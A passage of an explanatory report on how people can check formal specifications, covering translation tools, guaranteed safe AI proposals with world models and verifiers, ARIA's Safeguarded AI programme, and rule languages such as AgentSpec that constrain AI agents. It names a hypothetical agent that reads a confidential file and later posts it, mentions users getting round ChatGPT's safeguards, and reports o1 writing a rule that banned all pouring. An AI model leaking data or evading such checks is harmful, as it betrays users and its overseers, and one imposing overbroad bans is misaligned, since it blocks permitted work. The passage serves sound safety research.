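The results are also relevant to whether node counts measure understanding. Siu and colleagues' specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and up to four levels of nesting, and those in the follow-up had 43 to 97 symbols and up to five levels. Neither length nor nesting significantly predicted whether people answered correctly in either experiment, though Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications.

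Size still matters. The experiments used only short specifications, and nobody could read a tree with thousands of nodes. But among short representations, the kind of question and the choice of quantities may matter more than a difference of a few nodes. The seven-node tree above counts as explainable under Kinská and colleagues' limit of 15 nodes. It is explainable to someone checking a single plan, but its small size is little help to someone who wants to know whether blue always wins.

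### Translating between language and logic

People who struggle with formulas could write requirements in plain language and have a language model translate them, but plain language is often ambiguous. *LTLGuard* (2026), which describes a translation tool built on small language models, reports that one requirement can have several plausible formalisations that are not equivalent.

One solution is to ask the user before translating. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for missing or ambiguous details and asks about them. In one example, a user writes that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The tool asks how large the decrease should be and when the 30 seconds start. The user answers that x₂ should decrease by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. In an evaluation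 with people, the tool clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

But a clear requirement can still lead to a wrong formula, and the example itself shows this. The tool's final result is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

Under the same paper's definitions, the window from 0 to 30 begins at the start of the run. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ during the first 30 seconds of the run, not during the 30 seconds after x₁ exceeds 0.2. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, although the user asked for a decrease of 0.5.

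Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, add a check after a language model translates a request into a formula. A separate step puts the formula back into plain language without access to the original request. The user compares this restatement with what they meant, then accepts it or explains what is wrong. In one example, a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The first formula used F instead of G, and the restatement showed that it only required the blind to be closed "at some point" in those five minutes. The formula was right after one correction.

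In tests on 500 requirements written by experts, the strongest models produced a correct formula on the first attempt in about 89% of cases. With feedback, this rose to 98–99%. Other language models simulated the user, including deciding when to accept a formula. Experts then reviewed 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629.

Ye and Yin also tested the method with people, who accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 that used the four strongest models. These figures measure acceptance, not correctness, and the capture-the-flag participants were often satisfied with bad specifications. Comparing a sentence with one's intention is surely easier than thinking through every possible plan, but careless acceptance still does harm. When Ye and Yin made the automatic judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, the share of correct results fell from 76% to 62.5% for one of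 the weaker models, and from 99.5% to 97.4% for the strongest.

The method also cannot reveal what the user never thought of. An accurate restatement of the bus arbiter's specification would have repeated the designer's words, and the designer would have accepted it without noticing the gap.

### Showing behaviour instead of formulas

Examples can reveal such gaps by showing behaviour that the user did not ask for. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses dangerous traffic situations in STL and describes STL Debugger, a tool that draws example signals for a formula. The researchers had a background in logic and still found the tool useful for getting their own formulas right.

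Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further and do without a written specification. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the examples so far. It then picks two formulas that disagree about some sequence of events and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates one of the two. The program continues until it cannot tell the remaining formulas apart.

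In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow each pickup at some point. The program shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, the user rejects it, and the program discards the formula. It finds the right specification after 16 labelled sequences. It might similarly have shown the arbiter's designer a run with a grant that nobody had requested.

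So far, only a simulated user has answered the questions. The program identified all 36 target specifications when it compared every remaining formula, and needed about 16 labels on average for unrestricted sequences. However, the simulated user never mislabels a sequence, and a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the correct formula. If a person mislabelled 5% of sequences, the probability of at least one error in 16 labels would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Roy and Huang leave human users and incorrect labels to future work.

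## Proposals to guard AI systems with verified components

Most of the controllers described so far steer a single machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes using the same ingredients, a model of the world and a specification, to guard AI systems of any kind, including ones more capable than people. People would have to understand the model and the specification well enough to approve them, but would not have to understand the AI system itself. A rival approach is to write short safety rules for AI agents by hand, which requires no model of the world but gives up most of the guarantee.

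### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal puts three components around the AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable and how probable a violation may be. A verifier approves an output, or the system as a whole, only if it can prove that the specification holds in the world model or that the probability of a violation stays below the limit. The AI system can remain a black box, as an agent behind a shield can.

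Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Each component leaves something for people to read and approve:

| Component | What people have to approve | How to make it auditable |
|---|---|---|
| World model | the assumptions about the world and the conditions under which they hold | Write it as a program that experts can inspect, or that software can translate into plain language and back with little error. |
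| Safety specification | the acceptable risk and the meaning of words such as "harm" | Assemble it from small parts and have people check each one. |
| Verifier | the program that checks proofs | Keep that program to a few hundred lines. |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The top level for verifiers requires proofs short enough for a person to read. However, they consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, because a small, trusted program can check a proof of any length.

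The proposals are stricter about world models. A black-box simulator ranks near the bottom of the scale, and a model that experts have fully audited ranks much higher. For specifications, one of the middle levels combines a logical formula with neural networks that have learned to identify certain human concepts, such as harm. An auditor could follow the formula without knowing what the networks classify as harm.

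### Screening DNA orders

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept sequences that benefit health. Without the second requirement, a system that rejected every order would meet the specification, much like the cruise controller that always brakes. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease. The AI system must verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit.

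To approve this system, a biologist would have to judge whether the model covers every relevant way a molecule can do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much easier version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Its specification could be little more than a list of those pathogens, which would be easy to read but would not protect against others.

The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

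(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a system may run before it needs new approval. They also want software to compare the model's predictions with what happens, and to switch to a simpler backup system if the two differ.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up these ideas in 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper".

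The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it was dropping a planned machine learning research team because it now expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive without its help. It put the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. In May 2026, Ammann acknowledged in a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity.

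As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now puts more effort into using AI to verify software than into building gatekeepers for AI.

Auditing has become more important in the new plan. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to check carefully. One goal of the programme is tools that help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis reports no evidence yet that such tools improve people's judgement.

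Building the models also takes a lot of human work. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry while developing mathematical models of drug supply chains.

### Rules that people write themselves

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules that restrict AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or sending money. One of their rules reads:

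```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the family, the software stops it and asks the user. A rule can also end the task, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

The rule is easy to read, but its meaning depends on `is_to_family_member`, a function that a developer or a language model has to write. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The user may also know another Bob, such as a new employee. If the function compares only first names, the rule looks the same, but the money can go to the wrong person.

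Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent, first with rules they wrote themselves and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | flagged 333 of 422 programs | caught 87% of risky cases |
| Controls a household robot | no hazardous task completed | caught 96% of risky cases |
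| Drives a car | obeyed the law in all eight scenarios | prevented violations in five of eight |

Of the 89 programs that the hand-written rules did not flag, 58 came from two categories in which the agent had not produced the fault it was told to produce. Without these, the rules flagged 91%. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues based their rules on the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results provide little evidence of how well the rules would catch dangers that nobody has described in advance.

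Some of o1's mistakes would be easier to spot than others. A reader would probably notice that, when asked to prevent harmful pouring, it banned all pouring, even for watering a houseplant. But a reader would have to look inside the function to discover that o1 had treated only the files and folders named in its examples as sensitive. Wang and colleagues describe their language as human-interpretable, but they did not test it on readers.

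### What the rules cannot guarantee

AgentSpec has no model to predict an action's effects. Someone writing a rule for the hot-water tank would have to calculate the level above which the valve must not open, whereas synthesis derived that level from a model. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule covers, while a verifier blocks any output it cannot prove safe.

A sequence of actions can also be harmful when each step looks harmless by itself. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and later post its contents online. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) criticises AgentSpec and similar tools for inspecting each action in isolation. AgentSpec's formal definition does give its functions access to the agent's history, so a programmer could check for such sequences. However, the check would be in the functions'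 code, where someone reading only the rule would not see it.

Two newer systems can express more in their rules than AgentSpec can. *VIGIL* (2026) adds temporal operators to rules that look like ordinary access permissions, and identifies the action that broke a rule. The language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can trace where information came from, even through several agents. However, readers of formal specifications often misunderstand temporal operators. Rules about past events also work only if the software records the right events, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found to matter as much as the rule language.

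*Soteria* (2026) comes closer to the guaranteed safe approach. A language model translates a written policy into formal specifications, and people add any that are missing. The software then verifies the agent's plan before the agent starts and blocks forbidden actions while it runs. For a payment, the specification might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that a confirmation number is returned. These specifications are a small world model that covers only what each tool needs and does.

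It is hard to tell how much these systems help in practice. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that each system came with its own benchmark, and that most evaluations covered only safety attacks. In the paper's own experiment, adding similar checks to an agent had no significant effect.

### Can a model be both rich enough and readable?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Dickson adds that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the models of biology some proposals need are "like a thousand years of progress" away.

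AI is making rapid progress in science and mathematics, so estimates like this may soon be outdated. But even if AI led to an accurate model of biology sooner, people would not necessarily be able to read it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could audit them, because the knowledge behind the system's plans may be as opaque as the system itself.

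They acknowledge this conflict in the case of human behaviour, where a model may have to be either readable or accurate. They propose a model that allows a range of behaviour, and they require safety for all of it. The cruise controller's model treats the front car the same way. Such a model is easy to read, but if it allows too much behaviour, it can rule out useful actions, as the modelling error at the edge of Ego's sensor range did.

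That error also points to a weakness in keeping the AI system a black box. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the controller. Auditors of a guaranteed safe system might be able to read only the model and the specification, so they would need another way to notice such mistakes, for example by examining which outputs the verifier rejects.

One argument for the proposal is that a model of a system is often simpler than a good controller for that system. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the rules of chess with a program that plays chess well, though they leave open whether the same is true in other areas. ACAS X gives the argument some support, since engineers could discuss its model and penalties but could not read its table.

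Another reply is to choose systems that are easier to model. A collaborator of Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, responded to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. This works for a login system or a chip with a built-in time limit. It helps less with an AI system that gives medical advice, because engineers cannot redesign patients to make them easier to model.

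Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not see it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those building general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once people can reuse specifications and methods, which has started to happen for software.

### Who checks a specification written by a machine?

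Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Bugs in Software") reports that they covered 239 entry points, or places where a program can call a library, which is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point.

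Nobody needs to read these lines of proof, because a separate program, Rocq, checked them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected proofs to suit language models because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

But Claude also wrote the specifications, by converting existing tests into mathematical statements. Rocq can check that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification describes what the library's users need. The proofs cover only particular properties and inputs, and only single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux. A user who knows only that a library is "verified" could easily think that more has been proved.

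If proofs keep getting easier to produce, reading what was proved will probably become the harder step. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor ARIA has measured how long people take to check a specification or how often they get it wrong. The capture-the-flag participants judged only 45% of much shorter specifications correctly, though they were mostly beginners. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that even a verified application can behave in ways its designers did not anticipate.

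How hard this step is depends on the subject. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But the hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. "This program never writes outside its memory" is also fairly clear. There is no comparable agreement on what counts as a harmful DNA sequence or harmful advice.

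Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by criticising specifications and generating cases in which two candidate specifications differ. A person would then judge a few concrete cases instead of a long formula, as in Roy and Huang's method. This seems more promising than asking people to approve formulas, but someone still has to decide which cases to show. If the AI that wrote the specification also chooses the cases, it may miss the same problem twice, so a separate program should at least help choose them.
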